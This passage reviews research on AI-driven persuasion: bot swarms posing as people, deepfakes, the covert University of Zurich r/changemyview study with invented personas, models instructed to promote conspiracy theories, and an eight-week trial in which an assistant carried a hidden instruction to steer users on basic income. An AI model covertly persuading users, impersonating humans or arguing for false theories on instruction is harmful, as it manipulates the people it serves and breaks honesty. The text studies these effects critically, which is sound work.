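Unlike all of these agents, the groups that Schroeder and colleagues call swarms pretend to be people, which could make them more effective. Song and colleagues think their participants saw agreement between AI agents as mere repetition because people assume that such agents run on the same underlying system. Someone who believes five accounts belong to five strangers has no reason to assume this, and may both feel pressure to agree and treat the agreement as evidence.

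People can also move towards AI agents without knowing which of their partners are agents. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly and anonymously paired people and agents over 40 rounds. In each round, both partners described the same abstract shape and then saw how similar their descriptions were. The researchers varied the share of agents from none to three quarters.

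When agents made up an eighth of the group, they seemed to adapt to the people at least as much as the people adapted to them. From a third upwards, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. At a third, the agents supplied 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary, although the group agreed less than an all-human group. The agents' descriptions were alike from the start and changed little, so they drew people towards them. People at first avoided wording from partners they took to be AI, but gradually adopted it as it became common. When the researchers instructed the agents to stick more firmly to their own descriptions, the group agreed even less, but the agents had more influence on the ideas in whatever agreement emerged.

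There is no correct way to describe an abstract shape, and people lose nothing by adopting someone else's phrase, so this result is weak evidence about whether they would adopt a false belief. The effect appeared when a third of everyone's partners were agents. A swarm would have to fill a large part of a user's feed to match that, though it might do so in a small group or under a particular post.

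In other respects, a swarm is at a disadvantage compared with the agents in these experiments. Song and colleagues' participants spent about 24 minutes in conversation, and Lee and Lee's had to restate their opinion after every round, whereas platform users can close the app. In most of these experiments, the agents gave arguments, so the results combine the effect of repeating a view with the effect of the reasons given for it. A person unmoved by repetition might still be moved by a good argument, or by a wish not to be the odd one out.

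### Deepfakes and realistic pictures

Most of the laboratory evidence on repetition concerns written statements, but AI models also produce videos and pictures. In *Social media news use amplifies the illusory truth effects of viral deepfakes*, Ahmed, Bee and colleagues (2025) surveyed people about deepfakes, which are fake videos of real people saying or doing things they never said or did. According to NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025), the 8,070 participants lived in the United States, China and six South-East Asian countries. They watched four viral deepfakes, of Kim Kardashian, Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise. In the first, Kardashian appears to admit that she manipulates people online for money.

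People who said they had seen a video before the survey were more likely to believe its claim than first-time viewers. The gap was wider among people who rely mainly on social media for news, and higher cognitive ability did not protect them. Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as the illusory truth effect.

One strength of the survey is that participants met real deepfakes in their own lives. But the researchers did not decide who had seen which video, so it is hard to say what caused the gap. Suppose that half of all users are trusting, half are wary, and repetition has no effect on anyone. Trusting users rate the Kardashian video at 4 out of 7 for accuracy, and wary users rate it at 2. Trusting users follow more gossip accounts, so 60% of them have already seen the video, compared with 20% of wary users. The average rating is then 3.5 among people who have seen the video and about 2.7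 among those who haven't. The survey would show a gap of about 0.8 points even though seeing the video changed nobody's mind.

If a researcher instead decided at random who saw the video beforehand, each group would contain the same mix of trusting and wary people, apart from chance differences. A larger survey of 8,070 people can measure the gap precisely, but the gap would still combine the effect of repetition with the differences between people who had and hadn't come across the video.

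A plausible video may also seem familiar, so people who believe it may be more likely to say, wrongly, that they have seen it before, which would make the effect of repetition look larger than it is. Some people will have first seen the Putin video in an article explaining that it was fake, which would make the effect look smaller. The wider gap among people who get their news from social media fits the illusory truth effect, since they may have seen the videos more often, but it would also appear if platforms show fake videos to the people most inclined to believe them.

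Realistic pictures might increase belief in a different way, by seeming to prove the claim. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, had 212 Americans rate pictures and headlines, including 20 AI-generated pictures paired with false headlines. For each extra point of realism a person saw in a picture, on a scale from 0 to 10, their belief in the headline was 0.36 points higher.

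The same study contains an accidental and imperfect test of repetition. The 212 participants had already seen every headline once, when they rated how much evidence the picture gave for it. Guo and colleagues also asked 150 other people to rate their belief in the headlines without that earlier step. Repetition usually increases belief, but the people who had seen the headlines before believed the false ones slightly less (4.14 compared with 4.41) and the true ones about the same. Because they had both seen the headlines and rated the evidence for them, the comparison can't separate the two effects. But it fits the finding that judging a claim at first sight removes most of the effect of repetition. People who have examined an AI-generated picture closely may therefore be safer when they see it again than people who scrolled past it.

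### Experiments on Reddit

An experiment on a working platform would avoid many of these problems. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) ran one on Reddit between April 2025 and January 2026. They created some accounts that looked like ordinary users and others that were plainly bots, and used them to give a small award to people who had written a post or comment. Each award came with a short message that praised the person's logic, empathy or moral sense, or said they had won a lottery. Including a control group that received nothing, the experiment had nine conditions and 2,442 observations.

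The awards did not make people post more and hardly changed what they wrote. People who won a lottery run by a bot wrote less over the next 12 hours than people who received nothing. People praised for moral integrity by an apparently human account later got more votes on their posts. Neither result is strong, because Oda and colleagues did not correct for making many comparisons, and they say the gain in votes disappears with a stricter test. People were more likely to send a private thank-you message to a human-looking account than to a bot.

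This isn't evidence that Reddit users resist repetition, because an award contains no claim and each person received only one. Oda and colleagues also excluded communities about politics and health, where a false belief might matter most, and they couldn't tell whether most people had noticed the award. People's activity on the live platform varied so much from day to day that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

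A more notorious experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In 2025, the community's moderators revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted comments written by language models there for months. Some comments were written as invented characters, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers first used a model to guess the original poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. In the researchers' draft results, the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as ordinary users' comments did.

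The researchers defended the work by saying that the danger was serious, that they had checked the comments before posting them, and that people would have behaved differently if they had known. The moderators replied that nobody had agreed to take part and that the community's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. Under pressure, the researchers decided not to publish. *Science* covered the dispute in May 2025 under the headline "'Unethical' AI research on Reddit under fire".

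There are strong objections to the r/changemyview experiment. The forum's users agree to hear arguments, but they did not agree to confide in an invented victim of sexual violence, and they could not withdraw from a study they had never heard of. The experiment also had limited scientific value. It tested how persuasive model-written comments were when they competed with ordinary users' comments, and the comparison with those users was not randomized. It did not test how people respond to a claim they have seen many times.

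Oda and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee, but they didn't ask for informed consent either. They describe their deception as mild and say they avoided collecting more data because the awards didn't seem to benefit people. They report that Reddit has become less tolerant of bots since the documented abuse of language models. Six months into their experiment, the site quietly hid two of their human-looking accounts. Such experiments may become harder to run as the question becomes more important.

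Neither Reddit experiment varied how often people saw a claim or measured how much they believed it. The experiment on AI-paraphrased disinformation comes closer, but the researchers chose what participants read, so nobody could scroll past it. The research still lacks a randomised trial in which people see the same AI-written claim zero, one or many times over several weeks of ordinary scrolling.

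Such a trial would have to be large. If repetition had the effect that Ye and colleagues estimate for headlines, 0.17, the researchers would need about 540 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If only 60% of people noticed the posts, the average effect would fall to about 0.10, and they would need about 1,500 in each group. Oda and colleagues had about 270 in each condition. To find out whether a laboratory score predicts who is affected, the researchers would need even more people and would have to test everyone's susceptibility to repetition beforehand.

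The ethical problems look easier to solve than the practical ones. Researchers could recruit volunteers for a purpose-built platform, much as Velez and colleagues recruited people to use their chatbot, and explain the study afterwards. They could also repeat only true claims, as Hassan and Barber did in laboratory experiments. Because repetition usually raises belief in true and false statements by similar amounts, this would answer much of the question without misleading anyone.

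### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Some researchers avoid the cost and the ethical problems by replacing the users with language models. They have each model act as a person who reads a feed and decides what to share, then watch how opinions spread. This helps only if the simulated users respond to repetition as people do. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested whether they do.

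Bouleimen and colleagues told four models to behave like social media users and showed them five short feeds of four posts each. One post appeared in every feed, and the others appeared once. The models then rated the truth of the repeated claim and three new ones on a seven-point scale. They also rated how important, interesting and positive the claims were, because people tend to like things better once they are familiar (the mere exposure effect). If repetition raised all of a model's ratings, the model might be showing that effect instead of a specific effect on perceived truth.

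The table shows how much repetition changed each rating, across 336,000 ratings in all.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition affected each model differently. Gemma's truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, as the illusory truth effect would predict. Qwen's truth ratings rose just as much, but its importance ratings rose even more. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change, and its interest ratings fell.

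A researcher simulating a bot campaign would therefore conclude that repetition is powerful if they used Gemma and that it does nothing if they used GPT-5-nano. To know which result to believe, they would need data from people, which the simulation was supposed to replace. Larger models may behave differently from the small ones Bouleimen and colleagues tested, but that would only add more possible answers.

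Gemma seems the best choice, and Bouleimen and colleagues recommend it for simulations of misinformation. Its gain is roughly in line with the human evidence. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, five earlier exposures raised people's ratings by 0.73 points on a six-point scale. However, a model could match the human average for one kind of statement and still respond differently to paraphrases, distrusted sources or long delays. Delay is a particular problem because all five feeds were still in the text the model was processing when it rated the claims, so it didn't have to remember them, whereas a person who sees a claim again after a week may retain only a vague sense of familiarity.

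Simulated users are even less suitable for finding out which people are most at risk. When Bouleimen and colleagues ran the same set-up three times, each model gave practically identical ratings, even at a setting meant to make its answers more varied. The 336,000 ratings therefore come from four models and many different feeds, not from thousands of different people. Researchers can instruct a model to play a trusting pensioner or a sceptical student, but its ratings would only be a prediction of how such people respond to repetition. The researchers would still have to test whether real pensioners and students differ in that way.

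## Who changes their mind when an AI argues with them?

When a chatbot argues a case, most of its claims are new to the user, so someone who is easily swayed by repetition may be hard to sway by argument, and vice versa.

### New facts instead of familiar ones

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who tried to change their view, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

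Ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points on average, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. The strongest human persuaders were elite debaters, who chose the topics and spent about eight hours researching them. The AI beat them, and most returned after two four-hour sessions of practice against it.

| Persuader | Average shift (points) | Words per reply | Seconds per reply |
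|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 54 | 95 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 59 | 110 |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 9.7 | 55 | 92 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 | 294 | under 1 |

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Slowing it down also lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much.

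Without limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it was slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their minds. Belief in a claim follows a similar curve as the claim is repeated.

The number of claims can't explain everything, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive.

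People were poor at noticing false claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 19 models and 76,977 people in the UK. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, were less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Conversations changed people's views 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model.

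Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested the role of facts more directly with randomized experiments. Before elections in Canada and Poland, participants talked to a model that supported one of two leading candidates, then rated their preference between the two on a 100-point scale. People who had talked to opposing models ended up 10.0 points apart in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. When the researchers told the models to avoid facts and evidence, the gaps shrank to 4.2 and 2.2 points.

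The effect was smaller in the United States, where conversations about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris left the two groups 2.9 points apart. Participants in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The experiments are therefore a better guide to open argument than to hidden influence, which had only about a tenth of the effect in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues.

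### The same method can mislead or correct

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. The conversations reduced their belief by about 20%. In 2026, Costello and colleagues tested whether a model could also increase such beliefs. They recruited 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. The table shows how far belief moved, in points.

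| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 25.7 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 41.4 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 39.4 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to promote a false theory and argued against it, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Most of the other models argued for false theories about as effectively as against them. Instructing the model to tell the truth removed most of the rise in belief, partly because the model sometimes stopped arguing for the theory as it gathered accurate facts. Some of the rise remained, and a model can still mislead people by selecting true facts.

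People rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as giving them more new information than the AI that argued against conspiracies, which fits the idea that new information helps change beliefs. The false beliefs were also easy to correct. After a second model rebutted the false claims from the first conversation, belief in the conspiracies fell below its starting level.

The averages don't show how differently the changes in belief were distributed. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Misleading arguments tended to increase many people's belief slightly, while corrections made a smaller number abandon the theory almost completely.

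### Do some groups move more than others?

Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that people with very different views respond to the same information in the same direction and by similar amounts. If one group starts at 70 out of 100 and another at 30, a good argument might move them to 75 and 35, leaving them as far apart as before. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on political advertising and found small effects that varied little with the message, its sender or its audience.

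If conversations with AI work this way, knowing someone's age or party won't help much in predicting how much their views will change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* seems at first to support this. The researchers split participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, giving 49 groups. The AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them, by 3.3 to 9.0 points.

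However, these figures measure the AI's lead over humans, not how persuadable each group is. Suppose an AI moves younger people by 16 points and human persuaders move them by 10, while an AI moves older people by 9 points and human persuaders move them by 3. The AI's lead is 6 points in both groups, although younger people are much easier to persuade.

Only two of the 14 characteristics were reliably related to the size of the lead, which was larger among people who initially disagreed with the stance and among those who knew less about the issue. Both characteristics depend on the topic, so someone who is easy to persuade about housing could be hard to persuade about immigration.

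An experiment by Lin and colleagues on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics also suggests that people's initial views affect how far they move. Conversations with an AI moved strong opponents 14.8 points towards the proposal and strong supporters 5.6 points away from it. There were only 99 strong opponents, so their shift could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. The arguments for the proposal may also have been better than those against it, which could explain the difference.

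Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, describes a *PNAS* study in which AI callers debated politics by phone with about 4,300 American adults. Male-sounding and female-sounding callers were about equally persuasive. The outcome did depend on the topic and on participants' characteristics, according to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* ("The experiment with AI calls"), a 2026 article in the Russian newspaper *Vek*. Topic also mattered for Costello and colleagues, who found a total swing of 38.7 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for the supposed cover-up at Area 51.

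Differences between groups are much harder to detect than average effects. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations. An experiment with a control group needs about 240 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. If younger people moved by 0.48 and older people by 0.24, and each group made up half of the sample, an experiment would need about 2,200 people for the same chance of detecting that difference.

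A study of a few hundred people will miss most real differences between groups. The differences it does find will tend to look too large, because only an exaggerated gap is likely to pass a significance test in a small sample. If it finds no difference, that is weak evidence that the groups are alike.

When a large study finds no differences between groups, people within each group may still differ. Men and women could change their views by the same amount on average while some people of each sex moved by 30 points and others not at all.

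### Which traits predict a change of mind?

Researchers have run experiments of very different sizes to look for traits that predict who changes their mind when an AI argues with them. Costello and colleagues pooled their four studies and used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many characteristics for those that predict a larger or smaller effect. Lin and colleagues used the same method separately for Canada and Poland.

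Four smaller studies mostly tested decisions:

- Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave people hypothetical financial and emotional dilemmas. Some consulted a neutral assistant and others an assistant that secretly steered them towards a harmful option.
- Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed people answers from an AI, some of them wrong but accompanied by a convincing explanation, and asked how much they trusted each one.
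- Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had people talk to a model that asked them for money or promoted a particular hotel.
- Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, described a flood-barrier project in an invented city. People read experts' advice on its budget, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts.

| Study | People | What the researchers measured | Linked to a larger effect | No significant link |
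|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | 3,996 | Change in belief in a conspiracy theory, in either direction | More trust in AI; less frequent use of AI; slightly less education; being a woman, mainly when the AI argued against the theory | Age, politics, religiosity, race |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | 1,530 | Preference between candidates | More trust in AI (strongest predictor) | – |
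| Lin and colleagues, Poland | 2,118 | Preference between candidates | Being younger (strongest predictor) | – |
| Sabour and colleagues | 233 | Switching to a harmful option | Lower self-esteem, in financial decisions | Trust in AI, unemployment |
| Fan, Zhang and Yuan | Over 200 | Trust in wrong answers | Being younger; less education; more trust in AI | – |
| Fan, Ge and colleagues | 274 | Paying, or choosing the promoted hotel | More experience of persuasion | Trust in AI, AI expertise, education |
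| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | Confidence in the experts and the final decision | More trust in the assistant; higher self-rated AI literacy, for the decision only | – |

Trust in AI is the most consistent predictor. In the two studies where the link was not significant, it was still positive. Sabour and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more made more harmful financial choices (p = 0.09). Fan, Ge and colleagues estimated that each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of being persuaded by 1.12 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.39). For a three-point difference on their seven-point scale, the interval is about 0.7 to 2.7, so trust could have had a large effect or none.

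The link between trust in AI and persuasion is modest. In Costello and colleagues' study, one standard deviation more trust in AI added 5.4 points to the total swing in belief, about a fifth of the average swing in their first experiment. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants rated their trust after the conversation, so it might be partly a result of persuasion.

Trust in AI may also be less useful for predicting who is persuaded by social bots, since users often don't recognise them as bots. To test this, researchers would have to measure participants' trust in AI and then hide from them whether the speaker was an AI.

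The evidence on age and education is weaker. The largest study found no link with age and only a small link with education (1.6 points per standard deviation). Younger people were more easily influenced in Poland and in the study by Fan, Zhang and Yuan, which measured trust in an answer, not a change of opinion. Lin and colleagues' forest analysis of Canadian data used the 766 people who had talked to an AI model with no special restrictions, and the researchers split this group again to check the results. Another sample of that size might well produce a different list of strongest predictors.

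Costello and colleagues also report that people differed a lot overall. In the quarter whom the causal forest predicted to be hardest to move, the total swing was 17.5 points, compared with 39.1 in the quarter it predicted to be easiest. But the causal forest could also use the topic, the study and the AI model to make its predictions. Average swings ranged from 15.5 points for the truthful GPT-4o to 41.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, so much of the apparent difference between people could be a difference between the AIs they talked to. This problem affects the links with traits less because the researchers scaled each trait within its study.

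Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found that persuasiveness varies by model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, they tested seven models with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Claude models were the most persuasive.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people who are familiar with how AI models work seem less susceptible to AI persuasion. Consistent with this, Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users moved less, by 4.2 points per standard deviation of use, although people who trusted AI more moved further.

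Yazan and colleagues found that people who rated their own AI literacy highly were more likely to follow the assistant against the experts, although they thought it less competent. Their confidence may not reflect what they know about AI, and it may make them feel safe enough to stop checking. Self-rated expertise made no clear difference in the study by Fan, Ge and colleagues (odds ratio 0.90, interval 0.67 to 1.20).

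That study also taught some participants about AI, which gives better evidence than comparing people who already differ. These participants played the part of a language model going through its training, while the others watched a video on the history of AI. The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, but the interval was wide, from 4% to 65%. It made both the charity appeal and the malicious request for money less successful.

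Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a much shorter intervention. Before a conversation, some participants read a short notice explaining that language models can sound confident when wrong, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The models usually argued against the participant's starting view.

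Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. The results in points imply a smaller reduction of about a quarter, since people who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points and warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points on average. The two averages weight the topics differently, so neither percentage is exactly right, but warnings probably reduced persuasion by between a quarter and a half.

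In the second study, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this didn't help detectably more than the general notice. The effect didn't vary significantly between topics, and the notice didn't significantly lower trust in generative AI as a whole.

The notice gives people a motive to suspect, like the warning of party bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested and unlike the AI label that Gallegos and colleagues tested.

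It isn't clear whether the notice makes people more discerning or just harder to persuade. Both studies used political questions with reasonable arguments on each side, so people had no falsehood to reject. Orchinik and Rand say the notice's effect on attempts to correct false beliefs still needs testing. A notice also has to appear just before the conversation, and a bot operator will not provide one.

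### Does it help to know the target?

An operator might try to tailor the argument to each person. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) points out that information about the target helps only if different groups respond differently to the same message, which earlier research disputes.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising conversations. They gave the model the person's starting view and reasons, trained it on conversations paired with personal details such as age and party, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Personalisation raised persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any study, while telling the model to use facts added 2.3 points.

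Lin and colleagues removed personalisation for some of their Polish participants. Among them, the gap between people who had heard from opposing models was 1.6 points smaller, but this difference was not significant. The experiment was too small to estimate the effect precisely, and the interval runs from a 6.0-point decrease in the gap to a 2.9-point increase.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. These results agree with those of Hackenburg and colleagues on tailoring but not on interaction. The two sets of experiments covered different countries, issues and models.

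Personalisation can make an AI less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues told an assistant to explain its points through each participant's job, studies or hobbies, or to be warm, with praise and emojis. Each change on its own made the assistant less persuasive than a neutral version that gave everyone the same explanation. Doing both made it more persuasive than either change alone, but no more persuasive than the neutral version. The assistant announced that it was using the person's background, which may have made the technique too obvious.

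However, Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which a personalised GPT-4 persuaded people more successfully than human opponents did, except on subjects where people held strong opinions. Most conversations involve some tailoring even when the model has no information about the user, because it can answer each objection as it comes up. The experiments therefore mostly test whether a user profile adds anything to this tailoring.

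People can differ in how easily they are persuaded even if tailoring messages to them has little effect. Tailoring matters when different arguments work on different people. If Tom accepts almost any argument and Rosa accepts almost none, tailoring a message would make no difference to either, but Tom would still be far more at risk.

Someone running an AI persuasion campaign would probably gain more from a large stock of plausible facts than from a profile of each target. A campaign built on such facts can reach vulnerable people without first identifying them.

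### Has anyone tested both effects on the same people?

No study seems to have measured both the illusory truth effect and responses to an AI's arguments in the same people. In Canada, Lin and colleagues included 19 characteristics in their analysis, from income to belief in God, but none measured how much repetition increased a person's belief in a claim. Costello and colleagues recorded demographics, politics, attitudes to AI and a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories, but did not test the effect of repetition either.

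Susceptibility to repetition and to AI persuasion might be somewhat correlated. Repetition has its clearest effect on obscure claims, and the AI outperformed human persuaders by more among people who knew less about the issue. Someone who knows little about many subjects might therefore be easier to influence in both ways. But a standard repetition test would miss this difference in knowledge, because almost nobody knows the answers to its trivia.

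Trust in AI is the best predictor so far of who changes their mind in a conversation with an AI, but it has no obvious role in tests of the illusory truth effect, where statements usually have no speaker. Conversations also give people a chance to object. Someone who is inclined to believe familiar statements may argue hard when a chatbot contradicts them, or may give in when it presents a fifth fact in a row.

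Before comparing susceptibility to the illusory truth effect with susceptibility to AI persuasion, researchers would need to know whether the same people are easy to persuade from one conversation to the next. Most of the experiments tested each person only once. But in the three attitude experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 4,055 people held 16,088 conversations, or about four each, on different issues. The data behind the results are public, so it may be possible to check whether the people who moved furthest on one issue also moved furthest on the next.

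A test can predict who is easily persuaded in general only if the same people tend to be persuaded from one conversation to the next. If that tendency were weak, a link with the illusory truth effect would be hard to find. For example, if one conversation measured persuadability with a reliability of 0.20, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.11 in a study that used a typical repetition test, and researchers would need about 700 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

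## Who meets this content, and how often?

In most of the conversation experiments, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it with an AI. Outside an experiment, people have to come across a message before it can change their minds. Velez and colleagues measured how often people come across such messages when they use a chatbot for their own purposes.

### Eight weeks with a quietly biased chatbot

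Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to try a new AI assistant that could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. For four weeks, participants all used the same assistant and did small paid tasks with it, such as planning a trip, and their trust in it rose slightly.

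In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. The other 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the eight weeks. The researchers paid all three groups to hold at least ten conversations a week.

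The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation, when the conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation. If no natural opening came up, the assistant was to leave the subject alone. Velez and colleagues picked basic income because few Americans have a settled view of it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects.

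The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the message, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

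| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the AI's side, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

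The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and it is smaller than the effect of the open conversation only partly because fewer people heard the message. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on people who never heard the argument, the effect on those who did was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark seems to be much weaker than a sustained argument.

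Velez and colleagues also surveyed people weekly and found no sign that the effect grew over time. This is a weak test of repetition, because people averaged only 3.0 conversations mentioning basic income if the assistant argued for it and 1.8 if it argued against it. The effect may also have faded quickly. It was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and people with recent openings may differ in other ways.

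### Who moved, and how sure can we be?

The researchers estimated how many openings for persuasion each person's conversations would offer by replaying their earlier conversations to an assistant with the hidden instruction. The third of users with the most predicted openings later heard an average of 1.87 persuasive remarks, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. People with more predicted openings were not persuaded more. The effect changed by −0.003 for each standard deviation of predicted openings (95% interval −0.045 to 0.038).

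That interval is too wide to show that extra exposure makes no difference. If each remark had the same small effect, one standard deviation more openings would have added only about 0.014, well inside the interval. The experiment could have ruled out a steep rise with exposure but not a proportional one.

The researchers compared 17 subgroups, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. The effect was larger among the people who had used the assistant most beforehand. It was also larger among people who trusted the assistant before the persuasion began (0.060) than among those who did not (0.021), which fits the earlier finding that people who trust AI more are easier to persuade. But the difference of 0.039 (p = 0.38) could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.13. The researchers would have needed roughly 26,000 people, ten times as many as answered the final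 survey, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

The covert remarks and the open conversation also differed in whom they moved most. Covert remarks moved opponents of basic income more than supporters (0.057 versus 0.022), while the open conversation moved supporters more than opponents (0.42 versus 0.22). One likely reason is that remarks in favour of basic income were easier for the assistant to slip in than remarks against it, so opponents received more remarks. The people who move most in an arranged conversation may therefore not be the ones who move most in ordinary use.

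Compared with the control group, users were 0.13 standard deviations more likely to say the assistant was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose assistant tried harder to persuade people would probably lose more users.

In an earlier trial on the same platform, researchers paid participants to discuss the chosen subject, social media, with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant argued that social media is good for mental health. Their attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with those of participants who got a balanced account. The gap was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03, too small to detect, after nine weeks.

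All of this concerns a chatbot rather than a feed, where a bot account can post unprompted. But the bot's posts compete with hundreds of others, and users have not spent four weeks learning to trust the bot. Velez and colleagues also measured support for a policy rather than belief in particular claims, so a user could have come to believe one of the assistant's claims without changing their view of the policy.

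### A few people see most of the false news

In 2019, Grinberg and colleagues reported in *Science* that 1% of a sample of American voters on Twitter accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 election. The average person in that 1% therefore saw about 400 times as much of this content as the average person outside it. Eady and colleagues found in 2023 that exposure to Russia's 2016 influence campaign was nearly as concentrated, and that its audience was largely people who identified strongly as Republicans.

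Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the research in 2024 and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that a narrow fringe with strong motives to look for it sees most of it. They think public debate exaggerates how much the average user sees.

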